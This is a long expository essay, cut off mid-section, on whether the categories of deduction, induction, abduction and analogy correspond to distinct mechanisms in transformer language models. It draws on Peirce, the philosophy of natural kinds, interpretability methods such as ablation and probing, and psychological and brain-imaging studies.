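# Do human categories of reasoning match the mechanisms inside language models?

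## The four kinds of reasoning and how a transformer computes

Philosophers and psychologists commonly sort reasoning into four kinds: deduction, induction, abduction and analogy. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can handle problems of all four kinds, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the computations that produce the answers. Whether the four categories correspond to separate computations inside a model is an empirical question. A model might use one mechanism for deduction and another for analogy, the same mechanism for both, or several unrelated mechanisms for problems that a logician would put in the same category.

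Whether human categories of reasoning match a model's mechanisms affects how widely researchers can generalize a finding. If a model uses the same mechanism for all deduction, then a mechanism that researchers find when it solves one deductive puzzle should also appear when it solves others. Otherwise, "deduction" describes the puzzle and gives little information about the model.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

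In his 1878 essay *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to distinguish the first three kinds of reasoning. His example consists of a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag), and a result (these beans are white). Each kind of reasoning infers one of these statements from the other two.

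| Kind of reasoning | Starts from | Concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result |
| Induction | case and result | rule |
| Abduction | rule and result | case |

Someone who knows that all the beans in a bag are white, and that a handful came from that bag, can deduce that the handful is white. Someone who takes a handful from an unfamiliar bag, sees only white beans and concludes that the whole bag is white is using induction. For abduction, Peirce imagined entering a room with several bags, finding a handful of white beans on the table, and then discovering that one of the bags contains only white beans. The natural guess is that the handful came from that bag. Both this guess and the induction could be wrong, but the deduction must be right if its two premises are true.

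Uncertainty is still a poor test for telling the kinds of reasoning apart. Suppose we know that two-thirds of the beans in a bag are white. Concluding that a bean drawn at random is probably white is a deduction on Peirce's account, because it applies a rule to a case, even though the rule is a proportion. It is induction to draw a handful, find that two-thirds of it is white, and conclude that about two-thirds of the bag is white.

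Induction and abduction are harder to tell apart. For Peirce, induction infers more facts of the kind already observed, while abduction infers a fact of a different kind, often one that nobody could observe directly. In one example, the torn edge of an anonymous letter fits a scrap of paper from a suspect's desk. Induction supports only the conclusion that the rest of the two edges will fit as well. Concluding that the suspect wrote the letter requires abduction, which is riskier. Peirce conceded that an induction extended far beyond the observations starts to become a hypothesis, and that most theories in physics mix induction and abduction.

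Peirce also thought that these kinds of reasoning corresponded to different processes in the body. He matched induction to the forming of a habit, abduction to the replacement of a complicated set of feelings by a single one, and deduction to an act of attention. His physiology is dated, but he was making an early version of the claim that the categories match mechanisms. Philosophers still dispute whether the categories classify arguments or the processes that produce them.

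In 1878 Peirce called abduction "hypothesis". He later renamed it and gave it a new formula, in which someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be a matter of course if some supposition were true, and so has reason to suspect that the supposition is true. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) Peirce insisted on the "absolute disparateness" of deduction, induction and abduction, but admitted that during years of work on induction he had lost sight of what was distinctive about abduction.

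The meaning of "abduction" has never been fully settled. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, traces the problem to Peirce, who described abduction in one place as forming an explanatory hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Most scholars think Peirce meant forming hypotheses, but present-day epistemologists tend to equate abduction with inference to the best explanation, which includes choosing among them. Researchers who test language models have inherited this disagreement. Some give the model a list of explanations and ask for the best, while others ask it to write an explanation from scratch, and the survey finds no agreed definition among them. A model could have a mechanism for ranking the explanations on a list and no comparable mechanism for generating them, so anyone who reports an "abduction mechanism" needs to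 specify which task it performs.

### Analogy, and whether it is a fourth kind

The table of beans does not include analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner defines it in *Analogy* (2025) as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The classic test item has four terms, as in "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?" People tend to answer "fox", because a fox is related to a wolf roughly as a donkey is to a horse. With richer material, a person matches the relations in a familiar situation to those in a new one and pairs the objects that play the same role. Anything that is part of the shared structure in the familiar situation but missing from the new one then becomes a possible conclusion about the new one.

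The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing meperidine, which has a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that it made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had done that before. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also act as a narcotic, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller.

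Authors disagree about whether analogy is a separate kind of reasoning, and at various times it has been classed under each of the other three. Gentner calls it "an inductive process" because its conclusions can turn out false. Some philosophers have treated it as induction from a single case. John Stuart Mill treated it as a sort of sampling, in which two things that agree in nine known properties out of ten have a 0.9 chance of agreeing in the next one, but nobody can say how to count properties. Others treat analogy as a deduction with an unstated premise. If year, make, mileage and condition determine the price of a used car, then two cars that match on all four must have the same price, and knowing one price gives the other. That works when someone knows which factors matter, and Schaumann did not. Peirce's 1878 essay classed the inference from strong resemblance in some respects to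 resemblance in others as hypothesis.

Part of this disagreement is only about the meaning of "induction". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* used "inductive reasoning" for every process that expands knowledge under uncertainty, including abduction. Under that definition, abduction is a kind of induction, so it makes little sense to ask whether the two use different mechanisms. The question requires a narrower definition, in which induction means generalising from cases to a rule.

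### Carving nature at its joints

The usual image of good classification, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* quotes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, is of dividing things at their natural joints rather than hacking through them like a clumsy butcher. Categories that carve nature at its joints have boundaries that existed before anyone drew them.

Philosophers call such a category a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines it as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than people's interests and actions. The chemical elements are the standard example. An atom with seventeen protons is chlorine, an atom with eighteen is argon, and no element lies between them. "Culinary vegetables" is also a sensible category, but its boundaries depend on what cooks want.

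Natural kinds are useful for prediction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts water, dogs and hurricanes with an arbitrary class such as round and green things. Learning that something is a dog lets us guess far more about it than learning that it is round and green.

A familiar word may not name a single kind of thing. "Jade", for example, refers to two different minerals that look alike. "Abduction" could likewise cover two different processes, generating hypotheses and selecting among them. The philosopher John Dupré takes a more relaxed position, which he calls promiscuous realism. He holds that the world has many real divisions that cut across each other, and that which ones matter depends on the inquiry. On that view, the four kinds of reasoning could be one of several legitimate ways to sort a model's computations. Conventionalists go further and deny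 that any classification, even a scientific one, has a privileged claim to follow divisions in nature.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of the research on this question concerns transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, and the name for these running vectors is the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken it to a shared memory. The model consists of a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

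new vectors = old vectors + attention output + feed-forward output

Because every step is an addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers added. This lets researchers examine what a single component contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a vector called a query for the current position, and a vector called a key for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, called values, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads differ in what they pick out. One much-studied type, the induction head, copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The name does not imply that it performs induction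 in Peirce's sense.

The feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately. They expand the position's vector to a much larger size, apply a simple non-linear function to each number, and compress the result back down. Researchers credit these layers with much of the model's factual recall and with building new information from what the attention heads bring in.

Finally, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text.

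Given Peirce's rule and case followed by the unfinished sentence "These beans are", a competent model will score "white" highly. If it is using the premises at all, information about the word "white" in the rule has to reach the final position, and only attention heads can carry it there. This transfer does not by itself make the computation deductive, because a head that copied the most recent colour word would produce the same answer.

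### One forward pass and many

A forward pass is a single run from input tokens to next-token scores. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so it allows only a fixed number of successive steps. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write comes from a new pass whose input includes the earlier text, so later passes can build on intermediate conclusions, and the whole computation may take thousands of passes.

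A category of reasoning could fit one of these levels but not the other. A written solution might follow a textbook deduction from rule to case to result, while the individual passes do nothing more specific than retrieve and copy words from a few lines earlier. Two written answers might also look alike to a logician even though the passes that produced them relied on different components.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that most current techniques for tracing a computation explain why the model produced one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise. Evidence from these techniques therefore bears mainly on the single forward pass, and extending it to a long written argument takes a further step.

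### Tools for looking inside

In ablation, the crudest method, researchers disable a component, typically by replacing its output with zeros or its average value, and measure how much worse the model does on a task. A large drop in performance shows that the model relied on the component for that task, but not what the component computes. A small drop doesn't prove that the component was unused, because other components may be able to do the same work.

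Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one from a different input. In the beans example, a researcher could run the model on a prompt about white beans and again on one about black beans, then copy a single head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts towards "black", that output carried the colour. The researcher measures the effect by taking the score for the right answer before the swap and subtracting the score after it. Patching gives direct causal evidence, but only for the contrast the researcher chose, and it doesn't show what other routes through the model contribute.

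Researchers test many components and connections in this way to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model that accounts for its behaviour on a task, though usually only in part. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a problem is deductive or inductive, from a model's internal vectors. Success shows that the vectors contain this information. As Sawant and Krejčí stress, it does not explain how the model uses the information, and the model may not use it at all. Probes can also succeed by fitting noise, so a careful study trains a second probe on random labels and reports how much better the first one performs.

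A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the model's internal vectors while it runs. They often compute it by averaging the internal vectors over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. If adding the steering vector changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the direction has causal influence, but it may affect several things at once. A direction that works on one task or model also often fails on another.

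To use any of these four tools, a researcher must already have a component, a contrast or a label in mind. Sparse autoencoders require less of this and are good for exploring. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable word, topic or pattern, but they may not be the units the model computes with. When researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

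## What it would mean for a category to match a mechanism

Ablation, probes and steering vectors measure different things, so two researchers who each report "a mechanism for deduction" may be making different claims. The phrase can mean at least four things, shown here for deduction and analogy.

| Reading | Claim about deduction and analogy | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct components | Different attention heads and feed-forward layers do the work | Ablating some components damages deduction and spares analogy, and ablating others does the reverse |
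| Distinct representations | The internal vectors differ systematically, and the difference affects the answers | Probes or similarity measures separate the two, and changing the vectors changes the answers |
| Distinct algorithms | The model goes through different steps | A reconstruction of the intermediate results and their order |
| Prediction only | Knowing the kind of problem helps predict the model's successes and errors | Scores on many problems, with no look inside |

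Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task may only need to predict its errors. The other readings concern what happens inside the model, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The term "distinct representations" is ambiguous. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the content of a representation (what it is about) from its vehicle (the internal signal that carries the content). A model might have a vector whose content is roughly "this text is a logic puzzle". Finding that vector would show that the model recognises the genre, but not how it solves the puzzle.

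### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information (summarised in Khalidi, *Cognitive Kinds*, 2023). The computational level covers what the system does and why that is the right thing to do, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers the physical structures involved. Marr held that different algorithms can perform the same computation, and that different hardware can run the same algorithm.

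For a transformer, the computational level covers which answer is correct for a given prompt and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps for reaching that answer, which might be "find the rule, find the case, copy the property that the rule mentions". Heads and layers serve as the implementation, although they are themselves calculations running on a chip.

Suppose a model uses attention heads in layer 8 for deductions about people and heads in layer 15 for deductions about numbers, and both groups find the rule, find the case and copy the property. Researchers would count two mechanisms if they ablated the heads but one if they compared the steps.

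One mechanism can also serve several categories of reasoning. An attention head that fetches a matching word could retrieve a rule in a procedure for deduction and a corresponding object in a different procedure for analogy. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in brains neural reuse. Khalidi cites evidence that single neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* sometimes serve both sensing and movement, so looking at smaller parts does not always remove the overlap.

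A model's representations of two categories can also differ in ways that don't affect its output. A probe might separate deductions from analogies because one set of prompts contains "therefore" and the other contains "is to", even though the later layers don't use the difference. A model might also do worse at abduction than at deduction only because the abduction problems in a test are longer. The category would then predict scores on that test but not on one with problems of equal length.

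### Harman on arguments and reasoning

The four categories come largely from logic and the philosophy of science, which often use them to classify arguments. The philosopher Gilbert Harman repeatedly warned against confusing arguments with reasoning. His *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) treats reasoning as a procedure for changing one's beliefs, by removing as well as adding them. Logic describes which conclusions follow from which premises.

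Modus ponens is the principle that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together imply *q*. It has no exceptions, but it is not a rule that anyone who believes both premises should start believing *q*. Suppose I believe that today is Tuesday and that the shop opens on Tuesdays, and then I find the door locked. The premises still imply that the shop is open, so I should give one of them up. Even a harmless conclusion may not be worth adding, because a finite mind that stored every consequence of its beliefs would fill up with trivia. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, conclude that the usual comparison of induction with deduction is misleading, because the theory of deduction is not a theory of inference.

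A good way of dividing arguments into kinds may not divide the processes that people or models use. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?* (Heit and Rotello, 2005) used the valid argument "All birds have property C, therefore all robins have property C" in an experiment. Someone might accept it by applying a rule about categories, by noticing that robins are typical birds, or by remembering a similar sentence. The fact that robins are typical could also lead someone to accept the invalid argument from all robins to all birds. Heit and Rotello say that there are different kinds of arguments, but they treat it as an open question whether there are different kinds of reasoning.

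I think the best answer to Harman starts from what the tasks demand.

Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, but drawing one black bean from a bag refutes the inductive conclusion that all the beans in it are white. A system that reliably handles both kinds of reasoning must respond differently to new information in the two cases, so its processing must differ in some way. Harman also considered the possibility that logic is a technique, like algebra, that people learn and then use in some of their reasoning. A language model trained on proofs and textbooks could have learned such a technique. Researchers also tend to ask models whether a conclusion follows, which is a question about an argument and not about what to believe. Harman suspected that logic had some special role in reasoning, but said his own attempt to explain that role had failed.

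This answer establishes that there must be some difference, though it may be small. *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, a 2001 paper by the psychologist Lance Rips, contrasts two views of how people evaluate arguments. On one view, people place every argument on a single scale of strength, and a valid argument is one at the top. Judging deduction and judging induction would then differ only in where the cutoff lies, which would hardly count as having two mechanisms. Psychologists have tested this possibility by giving people the same arguments with different instructions.

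### Unsettled borders

Harman also gave a well-known reason to doubt the distinction between induction and abduction. Enumerative induction goes from "all observed A's are B's" to "all A's are B's". In a 1965 paper, which the book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* discusses, Harman argued that this inference is warranted when "all A's are B's" is the best explanation of the observations. In Peirce's example, a handful of white beans from a bag supports the conclusion that all the beans in the bag are white if that explains the handful better than rival explanations do. One rival is that somebody poured a layer of white beans on top. Warranted induction is then a special case of inference to the best explanation, and so of abduction in the present-day sense. Other philosophers have tried instead to treat inference to the best explanation as a form of induction.

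By 1984 Harman had extended the idea to all inference by finite creatures, which balances explaining more against changing existing beliefs as little as possible. The border between deduction and induction is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* reviews psychological and behavioural accounts of it, and accounts based on logical necessity or validity.

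Harman's 1965 argument is about what justifies an induction, not the steps that produce it. The chapter on Harman illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which somebody sees sandal prints on an empty beach and concludes that a person walked there. Schurz suggests that the mind unconsciously searches millions of remembered scenarios and keeps only the plausible ones, which would rule out odd possibilities such as the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. According to the chapter, Schurz gives no evidence for this search, and someone who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out.

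A language model might likewise generalise from examples without comparing explanations, even if Harman is right about justification. But his argument creates a problem for researchers who report separate mechanisms for induction and abduction. On his account, many of their induction problems would also count as abduction, so they need to specify how they defined the two in their tests.

### Kinds as nodes in causal networks

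On Khalidi's account, a category is more than a label if it corresponds to a natural kind. He describes natural kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or loose clusters of properties, that have systematic causal connections to other properties. The members of a kind need not share an essence, and no single mechanism has to hold the cluster together. Scientists judge categories by how well they support generalisation, explanation and prediction, because nobody can compare categories with the world directly.

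If deduction is a kind in this sense inside a language model, learning that a problem is deductive should let researchers predict other things, such as which errors the model will make or which ablations will hurt its performance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains why these further properties matter. If psychologists define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the test measures intelligence by definition, and the concept is empty. Defining the "deduction mechanism" as whatever is active during one set of syllogisms has the same problem.

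Khalidi does not expect cognitive kinds to match neural ones. He argues partly from evidence that different brain structures can perform the same function and that one structure can contribute to many functions. For example, neuroscientists long associated the hippocampus with memory for events and with navigation, but later work also links it to perception, attention and language.

His other reason is that cognitive categories often depend on a thinker's surroundings and history, while neural categories usually do not, or depend on different parts of them. For example, whether somebody is remembering a party or only imagining one depends partly on whether the party took place, which a brain scan cannot show. The two systems of categories therefore cross-cut, with one cognitive category covering several neural ones and vice versa. Something similar could happen in a language model. Whether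 it has inferred a rule from examples or recalled the rule depends partly on its training data, and researchers may not be able to tell which it did from the active heads.

On this view, failing to find a deduction circuit would be evidence against deduction having its own distinct components, but would not show that the category is unreal. Deduction could still explain and predict behaviour at Marr's computational level, which is broadly where Khalidi places cognition. This position is reasonable, but defenders of a category can easily fall back on it whenever the evidence goes against them. Researchers can guard against this by stating which reading they are testing before they run the experiment.

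### Sorting capacities by their origin

Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, propose sorting cognitive capacities by how they develop instead of by what they do, an idea they take from biology. Biologists treat a bat's wing and a human arm as the same trait, but not a dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin, even though the flipper and fin serve the same purpose. On the account Krickel and Goddu adopt, two traits are the same if the same developmental mechanism produces them. That mechanism must be necessary, meaning the trait cannot develop any other way, and it must have no backup.

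For cognitive capacities, the developmental mechanism includes learning and the environment. In a shorter piece on the same proposal, Krickel and Goddu compare birdsong with human syntax. Young birds and infants both need to hear examples early in life, and both practise before they master the skill. Krickel and Goddu leave open whether these similarities make song and syntax one capacity. They start from existing categories, merge those that turn out to share a developmental mechanism and split those that do not. More radical researchers would discard the existing categories and build new ones from brain data.

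A comparable test for language models would check whether deduction and analogy emerge together during training, and whether both depend on a component the model learned earlier. The comparison with biology is loose, since models do not inherit traits through evolution and often have backup components. Still, two abilities with different circuits could have a common origin.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

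Any of these tests requires a way to decide whether two mechanisms are the same. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that researchers cannot decide this from a system's causal structure alone. Lodestones and electromagnets are the same kind of thing when described by what they attract, but not when described by how they become magnetic. Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends, such as whether an electromagnet's power supply is part of the magnet or a background condition.

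These decisions depend on which capacity the researchers want to explain. But they identify the capacity through tasks, and often justify grouping those tasks by pointing to a shared mechanism. Francken and colleagues think research can proceed despite this circularity. They expect scientists to adjust tasks, capacities and mechanisms repeatedly in light of one another.

The same difficulty arises in transformers. Every kind of reasoning uses the same mechanism if we describe it coarsely enough, as a stack of attention and feed-forward layers, and no two prompts use the same mechanism if we describe it finely enough. It is more informative to ask whether the mechanisms for two deduction tasks resemble each other more than those for a deduction task and an analogy task, using the same measure and level of detail. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way to divide a network,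 and would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

### Five criteria

A claim that a kind of reasoning matches a mechanism becomes more convincing as it meets more of these criteria:

1. Selectivity: the mechanism matters much more for one kind of reasoning than for other tasks.
2. Double dissociation: one intervention harms deduction and spares analogy, while another harms analogy and spares deduction.
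3. Greater likeness within a kind than between kinds: different deduction tasks have more similar circuits or internal vectors than deduction and analogy tasks do.
4. Survival of a change of format: the result holds when researchers change the wording, layout or subject matter and keep the kind of reasoning fixed.
5. Doing better than a rival partition: sorting the tasks by kind of reasoning predicts the results better than sorting them some other way.

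Researchers have long used evidence from selective damage. Francken and colleagues note that it has served to argue that declarative memory, the memory for facts and events, is separate from non-declarative memory. The main weakness of this evidence is that any damage may impair the harder task first. The following table gives invented accuracy figures for two hypothetical models on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

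| Hypothetical model | Heads removed | Deduction | Easy analogies | Hard analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | None | 80% | 96% | 80% |
| Model X | Group A | 50% | 92% | 51% |
| Model Y | None | 80% | 96% | 80% |
| Model Y | Group B | 48% | 93% | 77% |
| Model Y | Group C | 78% | 64% | 47% |

In Model X, removing group A lowers scores by 30 points on deduction, 29 on hard analogies and only 4 on easy analogies. The hard analogies are exactly as difficult for the intact model as the deductions, so group A helps with difficult problems of both kinds. A researcher who tested only deduction and easy analogies would find a single dissociation and might mistake this effect of difficulty for evidence of a deduction mechanism.

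In Model Y, removing group B lowers the deduction score by 32 points and the scores on easy and hard analogies by 3 points each. Removing group C lowers the score by 2 points on deduction, 32 on easy analogies and 33 on hard ones. Difficulty alone cannot produce this pattern. If both tasks drew on one shared capacity, with deduction needing 80 units and easy analogies needing 40, cutting that capacity from 100 units to 60 would disrupt only deduction, and cutting it to 30 would disrupt both. No cut could disrupt easy analogies and leave deduction intact, as removing group C does.

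The result for Model Y might still reflect how the problems were written rather than the kind of reasoning they require. If the deductions were written as full sentences and the analogies as word pairs, group B might process sentences and group C might process word pairs. To rule this out, the researcher would need to write both kinds of problem in both formats and repeat the ablations. The researcher would also need several different tasks of each kind, because a double dissociation between one deduction task and one analogy task might reflect something peculiar to either task.

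Overlap between circuits for the same kind of reasoning can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a researcher finds circuits for four tasks: deduction in words, deduction in symbols, analogy in words and analogy in symbols. In this invented example, circuits for the same kind of reasoning in different formats share 50 per cent of their components. Circuits for different kinds in the same format share 60 per cent, and circuits that differ in both respects share 20 per cent. If the researcher groups the circuits by kind of reasoning, the average overlap is 50 per cent within groups and 40 per cent between them, which meets the third criterion. Grouping them by format gives 60 and 35 per cent. The kind of reasoning makes some difference to the circuits, but format predicts the overlap better. Researchers could also test rival groupings based on the number of steps in a problem, or groupings derived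 from the model itself.

Ablation results and overlap figures are mainly evidence about whether two circuits use distinct components. Two circuits with no attention heads in common could still run the same algorithm, so a claim that their algorithms are distinct also requires evidence of what each circuit computes and in what order.

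## How the test has turned out for human reasoners

Psychologists were asking whether deduction and induction are separate processes in people long before anyone could examine a language model. The categories came from studying human arguments, so human reasoners are the natural place to test whether they match mechanisms. Most of the research compares deduction with induction, with much less on analogy and very little on abduction.

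### The same arguments with different questions

Lance Rips gave people a set of written arguments and asked them to judge either whether each was deductively correct or whether it was inductively strong. If both judgements used a single scale of strength, people should have ranked the arguments in the same order under both questions. But in some pairs, the argument that people more often called correct was the one they less often called strong.

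The flips came from arguments in which validity and plausibility conflict. For example, "If Ann waters the plant, it turns to stone; Ann waters the plant; so it turns to stone" is valid but implausible. "Ann waters the plant, so it grows" is plausible but invalid, because the plant could still die.

Heit and Rotello adapted this method for their arguments about birds and robins. People who judged deductive validity separated valid from invalid arguments better than people who judged inductive strength, and Heit and Rotello concluded that a stricter cutoff could not explain the difference. In 2011 Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer found that four earlier experiments with "if... then" arguments were consistent with a single process. They ran two new experiments that set validity against plausibility and reported a double dissociation, in which participants favoured the valid arguments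 under deductive instructions and the plausible ones under inductive instructions. They argued from this that at least two processes must contribute to the judgements.

### One scale with two thresholds

A single process can produce more of this than one might expect. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, treats a yes-or-no judgement as a comparison between a noisy internal quantity and a threshold.

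Suppose every argument a person reads produces a feeling of strength, measured on a single scale. Strength averages 2 for valid arguments and 1 for invalid ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When asked whether the conclusion is plausible, the person says yes if the strength exceeds 0.5, but when asked whether it must follow, only if the strength exceeds 1.5.

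For a valid argument under the induction question, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and 93 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point. The same method gives the other three figures.

| Question | Accepts valid arguments | Accepts invalid arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (threshold 0.5) | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Deduction (threshold 1.5) | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

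This imaginary person evaluated every argument in the same way and only moved the threshold. Validity still seems to matter much more for deduction, because under induction 93 per cent is already close to the maximum, which makes the difference smaller. A standard statistical analysis would show an interaction between validity and the question. Psychologists have often taken interactions like this as evidence of two processes, but this one arose without any change in how the person evaluated the arguments.

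Heit and Rotello knew about this problem and did not rely on raw percentages. The usual correction converts each acceptance rate into a distance from the threshold, measured in standard deviations, and then subtracts. In the example, the difference between valid and invalid arguments becomes 1 for both questions, so the interaction disappears. But this measure assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If valid arguments had a standard deviation of 2 and nothing else changed, the measure would be 0.25 for induction and 0.75 for deduction, even though there is still only one scale. The example doesn't show whether the widths differed in Heit and Rotello's experiments.

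Rips's reversals are a more serious problem for a single scale. With the fixed thresholds and equal spreads of the first example, the stronger argument is always accepted more often. The order can reverse only if the thresholds depend on the material. Suppose a person uses the usual threshold of 1.5 for both arguments when judging validity, but when judging plausibility uses 0.5 for sensible-sounding arguments and 2.5 for absurd-sounding ones. Under deduction, the valid but absurd argument is accepted 69 per cent of the time and the sensible-sounding one 31 per cent. Under induction, these figures swap. A single scale can therefore produce the reversals, but a sceptic could fairly reply that a second process is now setting the thresholds.

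According to *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* (Oaksford, 2015), Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman argued that the difference may come from the meanings of "necessary" and "plausible" in the questions, while the underlying reasoning is probabilistic in both cases. It takes more certainty to call a conclusion necessary than to call it plausible, just as it takes more height to call someone a giant than to call them tall.

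### Tests that use only rises and falls

Someone who infers two processes from an interaction usually assumes that equal changes in how strong an argument feels produce equal changes in the percentage of people who accept it. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, point out that this is probably false, since percentages have limits and feelings of strength may not. They assume only that acceptance does not fall as strength rises.

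State-trace analysis builds on that assumption. Researchers plot each experimental condition as a point, with its acceptance rate on one task along one axis and its rate on a second task along the other. If a single hidden quantity drives both tasks, all the points should lie on one curve that never falls. When one condition scores higher than another on the first task but reliably lower on the second, a single quantity can't explain both results.

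Stephens, Matzke and Hayes illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments with or without time pressure. Under pressure, validity affected their answers less and the believability of the conclusion affected them more. When plotted, the four types of argument fell very close to a single rising curve, even though the change had looked like a slow logical process giving way to a fast intuitive one. The same thing happened with many of the dissociations in nine papers on intuitive and reflective reasoning and 28 on how people learn categories.

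That research was about fast and slow thinking and about learning categories, so it bears on deduction and induction only indirectly. A single curve also does not prove that there is only one process, because two processes whose outputs rise and fall together would produce the same pattern.

*Are there two processes in reasoning?* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2018) applies a related technique, signed difference analysis, directly to deduction and induction. The technique tests whether a given model allows the observed combination of rises and falls in several measures between two conditions. Here the measures are the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments under each question.

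For example, suppose a change to the experiment leads people to accept more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones when they judge plausibility. If people make both judgments on a single scale with constant spreads, the averages for valid and invalid arguments must have moved apart. The same change then cannot make people accept fewer valid arguments and more invalid ones when they judge validity, wherever they set their threshold for validity. A model with a separate scale for each question allows both results.

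Stephens, Dunn and Hayes derived a large set of models with one or two dimensions and tested them on three data sets: Singmann and Klauer's results, a database of similar studies, and a new experiment designed to tell the models apart. Almost all the models failed, including every two-dimensional model they could test. The only model that fitted all three data sets had a single dimension of argument strength and independent thresholds for induction and deduction.

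This is the strongest behavioural evidence against two processes, especially as it covers the data that Singmann and Klauer had used to argue for them. However, no data could count against some two-process models, because they are flexible enough to allow every combination of rises and falls. A single dimension of strength could also reflect more than one mechanism. A person might arrive at a feeling of strength by applying a rule, remembering a similar case or picturing the situation, and all three could contribute to the same number. Similarly, a language model's score for the word "yes" is one number, whichever attention heads contributed to it.

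### Brain scans and brain stimulation

Brain imaging might detect separate processes that don't show up in acceptance rates. In *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, Heit (2015) explains that when two theories differ on whether two tasks use the same processes, different patterns of brain activity support the theory that the processes differ. This assumes that a single process does not run in different brain regions for the two tasks being compared.

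Heit reviewed four imaging studies that compared deduction with induction. Three of them used the same arguments for both and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity for the two tasks, and three found more activity for induction in the left frontal cortex, though in different parts of it. Heit thought this made a good case for two processes, but warned that activity can also differ because people say yes at different rates. Given equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, even the imaginary person with one scale would say yes 81 per cent of the time to the induction question and 50 per cent of the time to the deduction question.

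The fourth study, by Vinod Goel and Raymond Dolan in 2004, used different arguments for the two tasks. They scanned 16 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Deduction produced more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area associated with language, while induction produced more in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Oaksford observes that the two tasks otherwise activated much the same system, and suspects that the difference came from the structure of the arguments. Deductions depend on words such as "if" and "all", while the premises of an induction can be a plain list of facts, such as how many teeth cats and lions have.

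A region that is active during a task may not be necessary for it, so Fresnoza, Büsche and colleagues (2024) tried to change how these two areas worked by passing a weak electric current through the scalp for ten minutes (*Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus...*). Twenty people received the current over the inferior frontal gyrus and another 21 over the dorsolateral area. Each person also had a sham session, and neither participants nor experimenters knew which session was which.

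A clean double dissociation would have linked the inferior frontal gyrus to deduction and the dorsolateral area to induction. Stimulating the inferior frontal gyrus slowed people down on easy deductions, but it also made them less accurate on some easy inductions. Stimulating the dorsolateral area made people faster and more accurate on difficult inductions about categories ("all A are B") but less accurate on difficult inductions about conditions ("if A then B"). Fresnoza and colleagues call this a partial dissociation, which seems generous to me, since the form of the argument determined whether stimulation helped or hurt.

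### The multiple demand network and its neighbour

Newer imaging studies locate brain networks separately in each person, which avoids blurring neighbouring areas together. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning...*. They scanned 29 adults, not all of whom did every task.

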